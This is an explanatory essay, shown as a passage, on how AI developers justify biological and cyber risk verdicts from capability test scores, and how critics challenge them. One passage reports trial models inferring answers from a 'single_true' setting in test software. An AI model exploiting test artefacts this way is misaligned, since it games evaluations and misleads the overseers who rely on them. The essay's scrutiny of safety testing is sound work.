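# How AI developers justify risk verdicts that seem milder than their test scores

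## From a test score to a risk verdict

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Much of the testing concerns biology, because a model that can explain laboratory work to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to make a weapon. Developers have often reported that a model scored close to or above human specialists in biology, yet concluded that it was below the level at which they would require stronger protections. People disagree about whether both can be true, partly over the biology and partly over what a test score can prove.

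### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to tracking three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The policy covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, after a model called Astra came near a cybersecurity limit. The 2025 version applied to the verdict that drew the most pointed criticism.

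Frameworks are based on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger protections in place. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be.

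Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic supposes there are perhaps hundreds. All four definitions describe what people could do with a model's help, and none includes a test score, so the developer has to decide for itself whether a model's scores mean it has crossed a threshold.

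A developer publishes a model's test results and its risk conclusions in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on the tests for High biological capability and another on the tests for Critical capability, followed by sections on safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) summarized OpenAI's verdicts in that card as High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

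### How a developer gets from a test to a verdict

Testers begin with elicitation, in which they try to draw out everything the model can do with a given set of prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. OpenAI says it aims to come close to what a determined attacker could extract. It therefore tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, using the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods, and poor elicitation has sometimes made models look far weaker than they were.

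The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts biology tests by method. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, which a program usually grades. In red-team exercises, people probe the model interactively, as an attacker might. In controlled studies, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with alternatives such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. For example, if novice bakers get a soufflé to rise six times in ten with a cooking app and five times in ten with a cookbook, the app's uplift is ten percentage points, regardless of how the app would score on a written baking exam. The capability thresholds concern uplift, whereas benchmarks, which are much easier to repeat for every new model, test the model by itself.

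A low benchmark score can settle a question that a high one leaves open. This is the idea behind a rule-out test, a test easier than the real danger, so that clear failure on it shows the danger is absent. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim the length may or may not manage the Channel. Everything depends on the test really being the easier of the two. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the evidence on OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview, turns on exactly that condition, with the question "Is this test clearly easier than helping a novice?" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

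OpenAI also sets what it calls indicative thresholds, which are scores it chooses in advance as a sign, but not proof, that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Similarly, a doctor who sees a temperature of 39 degrees looks for an infection but doesn't yet know that there is one.

Testers interpret a model's score by comparing it with an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". But a test can have several baselines. Testers may use the average expert, an expert better than 80% of the others, or the consensus of a group, and the same score can beat the average but fall well short of the consensus.

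The last steps are matters of judgment. At OpenAI the scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for "deep dives", which include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside testers. It bases its finding on the scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and stop there. OpenAI sets no formula for a model that scores above them. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

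If the model is above a threshold, the developer next considers safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. They include refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, checks on account holders, and protection of the model's files against theft. Safeguards make misuse harder without reducing the model's underlying ability. Residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place, such as the chance that a filter fails. Ability and safeguards need separate measurements, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how testers can make them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested versions of one underlying model with all biological safeguards, with only some of them, and with none.

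### The complaint

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that the published reasoning mostly fails to connect the scores with the verdicts. His main example from biology was o3, an OpenAI model from spring 2025, for which OpenAI reported four biology tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning that it would soon be too easy to tell strong models apart. On the other three, by Stein-Perlman's account, o3 matched or substantially beat the experts. Yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, and so still short of High.

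The results in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* are more mixed than that account suggests. In the table, "helpful-only" means a version of a model that OpenAI trains to answer even unsafe requests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making and releasing a biological threat | Helpful-only o3 scored above 20% in every category; OpenAI called the test close to saturation |
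| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that go wrong | o3 beat the average human score of 40%, as did older OpenAI models |
| 108 open-ended questions on errors in published lab protocols | Every version fell short of the experts' consensus (54%); only helpful-only o3 with web browsing beat the median expert (42%) |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down | o3 beat an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but not the consensus (80%) |

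The phrase "at or above the expert baseline" is true only against the lower baselines, and on the lab protocols it is true of only one version of the model. A defender of OpenAI could fairly say that o3 had not yet matched a group of experts working at their best.

OpenAI did not say that, however, so the complaint still has force. To get from these scores to its verdict, the company must assume that a model with such scores cannot yet give a novice meaningful help. In the card's biology section, OpenAI neither defends this assumption nor states which score, against which baseline, would have refuted it. For example, even GPT-4o, a much earlier model, beat the average human score on the virology test. Either beating that score is not a sign of High capability, or OpenAI had overlooked the sign in a model already on the market. OpenAI does not say which in the card.

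OpenAI partly explained its verdict by writing that its models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal. This explains why help to experts does not count toward a High rating, which concerns help to novices, but not why a model that is useful to an expert planner would be of little use to a novice.

Stein-Perlman found the same gap at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because, it said, the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern".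 It published scores and mentioned pass marks for many of the tests, but mostly didn't explain what the marks meant. Stein-Perlman observed that the company instead repeatedly said Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4.

That comparison is weak support for a verdict because Anthropic had said only that Opus 4 might be dangerous. Opus 4 could have been well past the threshold, and Sonnet 4 could have been slightly weaker but still past it. The comparison would be good evidence if Anthropic had known that Opus 4 was right at the threshold, since any weaker model would then be below it.

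Stein-Perlman thought o3's results seemed to point to dangerous ability, but allowed that some of the companies' odd-looking choices might turn out to be justified. The complaint does not depend on o3 being dangerous. Stein-Perlman asked developers to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. OpenAI had already accepted much of this standard. It committed in its framework to publishing "our reasoning for the deployment decision", though it reserved the right to summarize or redact to protect safety or trade secrets.

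### Three verdicts that are easy to confuse

Some of the disagreement comes from wording. A developer that says a model is not over the threshold may mean that it has shown the model to be below it. This strong claim needs positive evidence, most naturally a clear failure on a rule-out test. A spring 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set this kind of standard. It allowed Anthropic to release a model under its ordinary protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model just below a threshold would not qualify.

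A verdict that a model is below a risk threshold can mean that the developer has shown it to be below, or only that nobody has shown it to be above. OpenAI made the stronger claim about o3 when its advisory group determined that the model did "not reach the High threshold". The published evidence, from a model "on the cusp", supports only the weaker claim. The difference mattered because a model below High does not need a Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI must argue that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI did apply substantial protections to o3 anyway. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that the company's executives expected forthcoming models to reach High. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* concedes that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make biological weapons.

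Anthropic had the same difficulty with another danger, the automation of AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only if the model crossed the threshold.

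The remaining verdict is that the developer will treat the model as above the threshold to be safe, without claiming to know that it is. In its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI wrote "we are treating" the new models as High in biology and chemistry, which commits it to the precautions but leaves open whether the models could help a novice. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI instead made a finding about the model, saying it now believed that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer that already treats a model as above a threshold doesn't have to explain high test scores, as it would if it claimed to have shown that the model was below it.

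### Four defenses

Developers, and others on their behalf, have defended the milder verdicts in four ways:

- Thresholds describe real-world help, so no score crosses one by itself.
- Written tests overstate practical ability, because work in a laboratory also takes hand skills and know-how that a written answer does not require.
- The full reasoning would be hazardous to publish, since an account of what a model can and cannot do might guide the very people it is meant to stop.
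- Safeguards lower the risk that remains, so a developer may reasonably release even a very capable model.

Any of these points can be sound in general and still fail to support a particular verdict. Written tests may well overstate practical ability, for instance, but OpenAI would still have to show that they overstated o3's by enough to put the model below High.

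## The defense that thresholds describe real-world help

A developer accused of ignoring a high score can reply that its thresholds concern what people could do with the model's help. Whether that reply justifies a mild verdict depends on what else the developer knows about the model.

### The wording of the thresholds

Four developers word their thresholds in terms of what a model could help people do, and none of the wordings quoted here includes a test score. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as help to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and then deploy them. Anthropic has since reworded its higher threshold, now CB-2, again in terms of what people could do. *Gemini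 2.5*, Google's 2025 technical report on that family of models, sets the threshold at help that gives a poorly resourced attacker "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Meta (2025) sets its top threshold where a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In one such scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols", meaning lab work with real biological or chemical material.

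Meta gives the fullest argument for tying thresholds to real-world outcomes. It argues that such thresholds last longer, because abilities change as the technology develops while the outcomes people want to prevent stay much the same. It adds that the approach lets it "avoid over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". The history of testing partly supports Meta's argument. If OpenAI had tied its threshold to a score on its long written questions about biological threats, it would have needed a new threshold once models came close to saturating them.

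But it is hard to measure whether a model has reached such a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the thresholds of six member companies, all of which require the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that each developer must judge for itself how much help that is. Meta admits in a footnote that evaluation science cannot yet give a definitive number for uplift. Google DeepMind, writing about the later Gemini 3 Pro, calls its estimates of the harm from misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little data.

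The companies also measure help from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's May 2025 comparison was with the online resources of 2023, for attackers who had funding and up to a year but no initial expertise. Amazon and Meta compared a model with whatever was currently available. The Forum sees a case for a fixed year, since a moving one allows the standard to change over time. If each new model is compared with resources that include last year's models, every model can look harmless beside its predecessor even as models become more useful to an attacker.

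Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an example. It assesses Code World Model, a downloadable programming model. Meta found that the model scored at or below the level of three other downloadable models on biology and chemistry tests, and placed it in the lowest of its three risk levels. The verdict is reasonable under Meta's definition of uplift, because that definition allows the comparison group to use existing AI models. But the result shows only that Code World Model adds little to what attackers already had. The comparison would come out the same even if all four models could give a novice a great deal of help.

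Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" made the threshold even harder to meet, because Meta defined it to mean that the threat scenario would not occur without this particular model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies would both fall short of the threshold, since an attacker without one could use the other. In a later version of the framework, Meta instead wrote "substantially contribute," which a model can do even if comparable models exist.

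### The argument in four premises

The whole defense can be written out as an argument:

1. A capability threshold is an outcome: with the model's help, people can do something dangerous that they otherwise could not.
2. A test score is only a proxy for that outcome.
3. So a high score does not entail that the model has crossed the threshold.
4. Other evidence shows that the model does not give people that much help.
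5. Therefore the model is below the threshold.

Developers have asserted all of these steps, though not in one place. The threshold wordings establish premise 1. For premise 2, OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies", and Google says that its multiple-choice questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient to help malicious actors cause severe harm". Independent support for premise 2 comes from the creator of BioLP-bench, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, who compared its results with those of ProtocolQA, a test of much the same skill. GPT-4o narrowly outscored an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProtocolQA, by 53% to 48%, but scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench, by 17% to 7.1%. Two tests of much the same skill that show such different leads cannot both be exact measures of help in a laboratory.

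Premise 3 follows from the first two. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, they show only that a high score is not enough to conclude that the model is over the threshold. They don't show that it is under, because all three would also be true of a model that had crossed the threshold long ago. Its threshold would still be an outcome and its scores would still be proxies. The three premises therefore support only a verdict of "not proven". To reach step 5, the developer also needs premise 4, so the strength of the defense depends on the evidence for that premise.

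Premise 3 is also weaker than it may sound, because a score can be evidence for something that it does not prove. Take some invented numbers. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is over the threshold. Of models that are over it, 95% would match the experts on a certain test, and of models that are not, 30% would. If the model matches the experts, the chance that it is over the threshold becomes

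(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.19 / 0.43,

or about 44%. If it falls short, the same calculation gives 0.01 / 0.57, or just under 2%. The low score nearly settles the matter. The high score leaves it open, but it has more than doubled the developer's reason to worry, and the evidence for premise 4 now has to be strong enough to bring 44% back down.

Under OpenAI's and Google's procedures, a high score starts an inquiry, and that inquiry has to establish premise 4. OpenAI (2024) had its Safety Advisory Group analyze the data further whenever a model met, or seemed to be approaching, a score the company had chosen as an indicator. Google sets alert levels well below its real thresholds so that it has time to respond.

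### Google DeepMind's evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind used a version of premise 4 when it said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through key bottlenecks. It based this conclusion on open-ended questions, each about one step on a longer path to a weapon. Specialists judged how accurate, complete and usable the model's answers were. They found some answers precise and "potentially actionable", but the model did not give such answers reliably enough to help someone through every difficult step.

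This evidence is closer to the outcome than a multiple-choice score, and it is the right kind to offer. But it is very hard to check, because Google did not report how many questions it used, how often the answers fell short, or how good an answer had to be to count as enabling progress.

A second difficulty with the wording is that a model could meet Google's threshold, significant assistance that substantially increases an attacker's ability, without helping consistently or completely. In the same passage, Google acknowledged that the model might lower barriers at several stages for poorly resourced attackers and that it gave "incremental uplift" over searching online. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between incremental and significant help, which Google did not define.

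Making a weapon requires a chain of steps, and help with most of them doesn't help someone who cannot do the rest. This supports Google's defense only if a remaining step is impossible, rather than just hard. For example, a novice might have a 50% chance of completing each of the first four steps in a five-step task and a 10% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.6%. A model that raises the chance at each of the first four steps to 90%, without helping with the fifth, raises the chance of finishing to about 6.6%, more than ten times as high. If the fifth step were impossible, the same model would make no difference. So "not completely" could describe a harmless model or a rather dangerous one, and readers can't tell which without knowing how hard the remaining bottlenecks are for a person working without the model.

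The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Deep Think, a later addition to Gemini, may have reached the alert level for the same threshold. That does not contradict the verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google sets the alert level well below the threshold. Google took precautions while it was still evaluating the risk, so it did not have to rely on premise 4 in the meantime.

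### Righetti's two questions

A rule-out test is the most direct way to support premise 4 with a score. In autumn 2024, Luca Righetti, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined OpenAI's biology tests for o1-preview. For each test, he asked whether it was clearly easier than giving a novice real help and whether the model clearly failed it.

If both answers are yes, the test supports premise 4. If the test is harder than helping a novice, a model that clearly fails it may still be able to help one, just as an engineer who fails an advanced mathematics exam may still tutor a schoolchild well.

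Meta applies similar reasoning in what it calls an "absence validation test". It lists the abilities an attacker would need from a model in each threat scenario and checks whether the model has them. If it does not, Meta continues to train and monitor it. If it does, Meta tests further, because having the abilities does not yet show that the model would enable the attack.

The word "clearly" matters in both of Righetti's questions. A model that narrowly misses an expert baseline has not clearly failed, especially when better prompts or tools might have closed the gap.

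### The three tests of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 under an older framework with four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model was High if it gave help "that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Under its rules, OpenAI could release only models that were Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

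OpenAI wrote that the models did not enable novices to create biological threats, because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". That sentence is premise 4 for o1-preview. OpenAI was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it relied on written tests. Righetti identified three of these written tests as the stand-ins for laboratory help. The third column of the table answers Righetti's first question, and the last column answers the second.

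| Test | o1-preview's score | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did the model clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | Probably | No: experts with internet access scored about 79% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | 69.1% | Plausibly, but the questions are secret | Nobody outside could tell: OpenAI published no expert baseline |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | No | Yes, compared with experts (60%), though it beat guessing (20%) |

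ProtocolQA consists of 108 multiple-choice questions on faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI charted scores of 74.5% for o1-preview before safety training and 73.1% for a near-final version with it, but reported in the text that the final model scored 81%. OpenAI gave no human score, so Righetti compared the results with the score of about 79% that FutureHouse, which built the test, reported for experts who could search the web. Righetti thought a clear failure would have been solid evidence that the model could not help a novice in a laboratory. Since the model did about as well as the experts, the test could not rule out that it could help.

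OpenAI made the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents. According to OpenAI, only people who have tried the protocol themselves would know the answers to some of the questions. o1-preview scored 69.1% before safety training and 66.7% after it, the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI described the first score as a non-trivial improvement on GPT-4o, although the difference was 2.4 percentage points. Without a human score, a reader could not tell whether 69.1% was good or poor. Righetti pointed out that tests of this kind often contain faulty questions. In the virology part of one popular benchmark, only 43% of the questions were free of errors, so even a perfect expert may score well below 100%.

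Cloning Scenarios was the only test on which o1-preview clearly did worse than experts. It has 33 questions about cutting, copying and joining pieces of DNA, so o1-preview's score of 39.4% means 13 right answers, compared with about 20 at the experts' rate. Four of the five versions OpenAI tested had exactly this score, which made Righetti wonder whether something had gone wrong in the measurement, though ties are not very surprising with so few questions. An expert typically needs specialized software and between 10 minutes and an hour to answer a single question. FutureHouse designed the test to find out whether models could assist professional biologists, and some biological weapons require no cloning at all, so a model could fail it and still be of great use to a beginner.

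A lack of software does not seem to explain why o1-preview did badly. A month later, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, gave it and other models such tools and found no clear effect on this test. That makes the gap with experts more credible, but it does not make the test any easier, so the answer to Righetti's first question is still no.

Of the three tests, o1-preview passed the one that was probably easy enough for a failure to rule out danger. It failed another, but that test was too hard for a failure to rule out danger. The tacit knowledge test might have settled the question if OpenAI had published an expert score for comparison.

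A model's own score can also understate how much it helps a person. On an earlier set of long biology questions, OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. It later reported that GPT-4o alone scored roughly zero. Righetti, who compiled these figures from several documents, acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading between reports. If the figures are comparable, a person and a model together can do far better than either alone. Premise 2 would then also count against the developer, because a test score can understate real-world help as easily as overstate it.

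### The evidence about hands-on skill

Some of OpenAI's other results support its claim about laboratory skill. Outside scientists who tried the o1 models noticed that the models left out safety information, such as a risk of explosion, and suggested unsuitable containers for chemicals. A beginner who relied on such advice could have an accident. Six biologists who worked with o1-preview for a week all found it useful, but reported that it invented references and struggled with the details of very long protocols. On Cloning Scenarios, the model also could not reliably plan a complicated experiment on paper.

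OpenAI also tested whether models could do a laboratory assistant's computer work, such as finding a genetic sequence in a public archive or ordering DNA from a supplier. It concluded that they could not yet automate such tasks. This supports the defense less than it appears to, partly because the results seem to have depended a lot on how OpenAI set up each test. The version of o1-preview without safety training never found the sequence in ten attempts, while the version with safety training found it every time. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, succeeded every time at ordering DNA when OpenAI gave it a web browser. A novice can also order something online without help, so the failures are weak evidence about what a model could teach.

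Other results count against the claim. OpenAI asked 44 biology experts to compare models' answers with human experts' answers drawn from the best three for each question. The evaluators preferred o1-preview's answer for accuracy 72% of the time and judged its procedure easier to carry out in a wet lab 74% of the time. They read the procedures but did not try them. Still, clear and workable instructions are what a beginner needs.

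No test in the card involved hands-on work, so the scores did not establish OpenAI's claim that hands-on skill is necessary. That claim is a general belief about biology, and quite possibly correct. It is also not quite the claim OpenAI needed, because the model could meet the High threshold without replacing a person's skill. It had to enable someone with basic training, and it could do that by helping them acquire the skill.

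OpenAI's later verdicts suggest that it did not regard hands-on laboratory skill as a permanent barrier either. By spring 2025 it considered its models to be on the cusp of helping novices, and it has since rated models High. Those models still could not do the physical work, but OpenAI judged their help to be better. If better help can bring a novice closer to a weapon, then the missing laboratory skill was a matter of degree. Laboratory trials are needed to measure how much of it a model can supply.

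### OpenAI's revised tests

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Righetti publicly, but its December 2024 system card for the full version of o1 filled several of the gaps. It is unclear whether the criticism prompted this.

OpenAI later published expert baselines for the Gryphon test of 57% for the median expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. o1-preview's score of 69.1% was about 12 points above the median expert and 11 below the consensus. GPT-4o had also scored above the median. Because o1-preview had not clearly failed the test, its result could not have ruled out danger in September.

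OpenAI also made ProtocolQA open-ended instead of multiple-choice, which it considered harder and more realistic, and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates. Their median score was 42%, and every model, including o1-preview, scored lower. This supports the September verdict better than anything OpenAI offered at the time. But o1-preview nearly matched the expert average on BioLP-bench, scoring 36% against 38.4%, although the test's creator has said that those "experts" were graduate students.

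Even for the better result, the comparison with experts is a problem because the threshold concerned help to people with basic training. To help them, a model needs to know more than they do, but not more than the median scientist. A score slightly below that of people with doctorates would be a clear failure only if it were also close to what a novice could score alone, and OpenAI gave no novice scores for any of these tests.

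OpenAI did obtain some expert judgments that referred directly to its risk levels. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security contractor, worked through 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that had no safety training. They rated 22 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High or Critical. Premise 4 needs this sort of evidence, but the scenarios were about designing new weapons, so the ratings do not show what a novice could do with the model to make a known weapon.

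In the same card, OpenAI repeated its September sentence about hands-on laboratory skills word for word. A few pages earlier, it had warned that its tests were "a lower bound for potential risks", partly because people who use a model for weeks or months might find capabilities that the tests missed. A lower bound shows the least a model can do, but to conclude that o1 did not enable novices, OpenAI needed evidence of the most it could do for them.

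## What result would show that a threshold had been crossed

If no test score by itself shows that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer should be able to say what evidence would. A defense that fits every result gives no information about any particular model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their verdicts to show what evidence they might accept that a threshold had been crossed. Both judged their models to be below the threshold for novel biological weapons, but in cybersecurity OpenAI declared that its model had crossed the company's highest threshold.

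### OpenAI's tests for Critical biology

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biology, partly because it beat the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for that level. OpenAI used four other tests for Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or do the whole job unaided. Three of these are new and rely on unpublished laboratory results, so a model could not have memorized the answers.

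| Test | What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | How well altered versions of AAV, a virus that carries genes in gene therapy, will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 function | How single changes to a human protein affect what it does | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells that carry receptors from 35 mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
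| Phage co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next as a virus of bacteria evolves alongside a small ring of bacterial DNA | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

The tests use different units. In the AAV test, the model is given 5,000 sequences with known results and predicts the results for 1,100 more. The score measures how well its predicted ranking matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. ESM-2, a protein model that anyone can download, provides a simple baseline of 0.288, and Astra scored about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. In the SHP2 test, the model is given the results for about half of 411 mutations and predicts the rest. Astra's predictions accounted for 40% of the variation in the results, and the threshold is 60%.

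The coronavirus score is OpenAI's own composite, based on an experiment that used stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce. The phage score measures how little probability the model gave to the mutations that occurred. If it is an average per mutation on a natural-log scale, as is usual, Astra would have had to give those mutations about 24 times as much probability to reach the threshold.

Astra fell well short on three of the tests and came fairly close on the fourth. On two of them, it hardly improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529 on AAV packaging and 0.43 on coronavirus cell entry. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical treatment because no score was over its threshold.

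OpenAI is using the four tests here to rule out the danger, so they must be easier than the dangerous task itself. OpenAI makes that argument explicitly for SHP2. The model is given half of the answers and only has to fill in the rest, which is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

The argument is reasonable but far from certain, because designing something and predicting measurements are different skills. An expert with a laboratory can test many variants without being able to predict how each will perform, and a model that merely improves the choice of variants could save a lot of work. OpenAI also mentions no human score on any of the four tests. If the world's best specialists would also score below 0.60 on SHP2, a model could fail the test and still be as useful as one of them.

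### Where the numbers came from

OpenAI writes that setting a threshold for the three new tests "is difficult". It chose the numbers after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the phage test, it also used a statistical baseline that predicts new mutations from the places where mutations recurred in other runs of the experiment. It based the AAV threshold on advice from internal and external experts. OpenAI describes its thresholds as preliminary and expects to change both the thresholds and the methods as it learns more. It does not report how the 14 experts answered, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.60 was a consensus or the middle of a wide range.

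Two older tests that OpenAI is now retiring show why it might want to keep its thresholds open to revision. Both had thresholds based on a survey of 20 experts. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one did. Astra scored 0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 30%. OpenAI found that some trial versions of its models had inferred the number of right answers from a setting in the test software that contained "single_true". With that information, a model could score about 20% by guessing.

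In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences, and software predicted how well they would work. Astra beat a standard design program in 11% of cases, far below the 90% threshold. OpenAI objected that nobody had checked the software's predictions in a laboratory, so a model with a higher score might only be copying the software's mistakes. The experts had helped choose the thresholds for both retired tests, but that could not make the tests themselves good.

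The four tests also cover only novel design, which is one of five bottlenecks that OpenAI monitors. The others are creative ideation, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. OpenAI chose the five with help from a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. A model that was poor at design but excellent at the other four could still help an expert who was good at design, and these tests would not detect that risk.

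Some outside results were less reassuring. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, found that it was the first model to generate designable proteins within the limits of one of SecureBio's tasks. A version of Astra without biological safeguards reproduced published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results concern skills that an expert designer would want, though neither shows that Astra was Critical.

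Naming thresholds is still an improvement on OpenAI's verdict on o3 in 2025, when the company named no score that would have refuted it. If a later model passes 0.60 on SHP2, outsiders can now point to that threshold and ask OpenAI to explain. OpenAI has not said how many of the four thresholds a model would have to pass to count as Critical, or whether passing all of them would be enough. The most useful precedent is Astra's own High rating, which OpenAI applied as a precaution after three passes out of four.

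### Anthropic's reworded threshold

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.3 of its policy in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* sets out the change. (ConductAtlas is a service that tracks companies' terms and policies.)

| | Who has the model | What the model does for them |
|---|---|---|
| Older wording, as ConductAtlas summarizes it | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Assists them |
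| Version 3.3 | A well-resourced team | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist whom they would otherwise have to recruit, from designing the weapon to deploying it |

Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. Its reason was that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one.

That reason does not show that the threshold stayed the same. If Anthropic had raised it, every past argument that a model had not crossed it would still hold, just as a high jumper who fails at 1.5 meters would also fail at 1.8 meters. To show that the two thresholds are equivalent, Anthropic would also need to show that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

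In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model was below the CB-2 threshold because it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. But Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That assessment would suggest the model had crossed a threshold based on helping teams that already have experts, but it is compatible with the model being below a threshold based on replacing specialists.

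In Anthropic's defense, it made this statement about well-resourced teams, whereas the old wording concerned teams with moderate resources, and a model might help the first without doing much for the second. The change may even make the threshold slightly easier to reach, since a well-resourced team needs less from a model. It is also easier to test whether a model can replace a specialist than whether it gives help of some unspecified size, because a developer can give the model to people who lack the specialty and see whether they do as well as people who have it.

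The new wording probably did raise the threshold for a model like Mythos 5, whatever Anthropic intended. Anthropic also later used stronger wording than "clarification" when it listed "Updated threshold for development of novel biological and chemical weapons" in the contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

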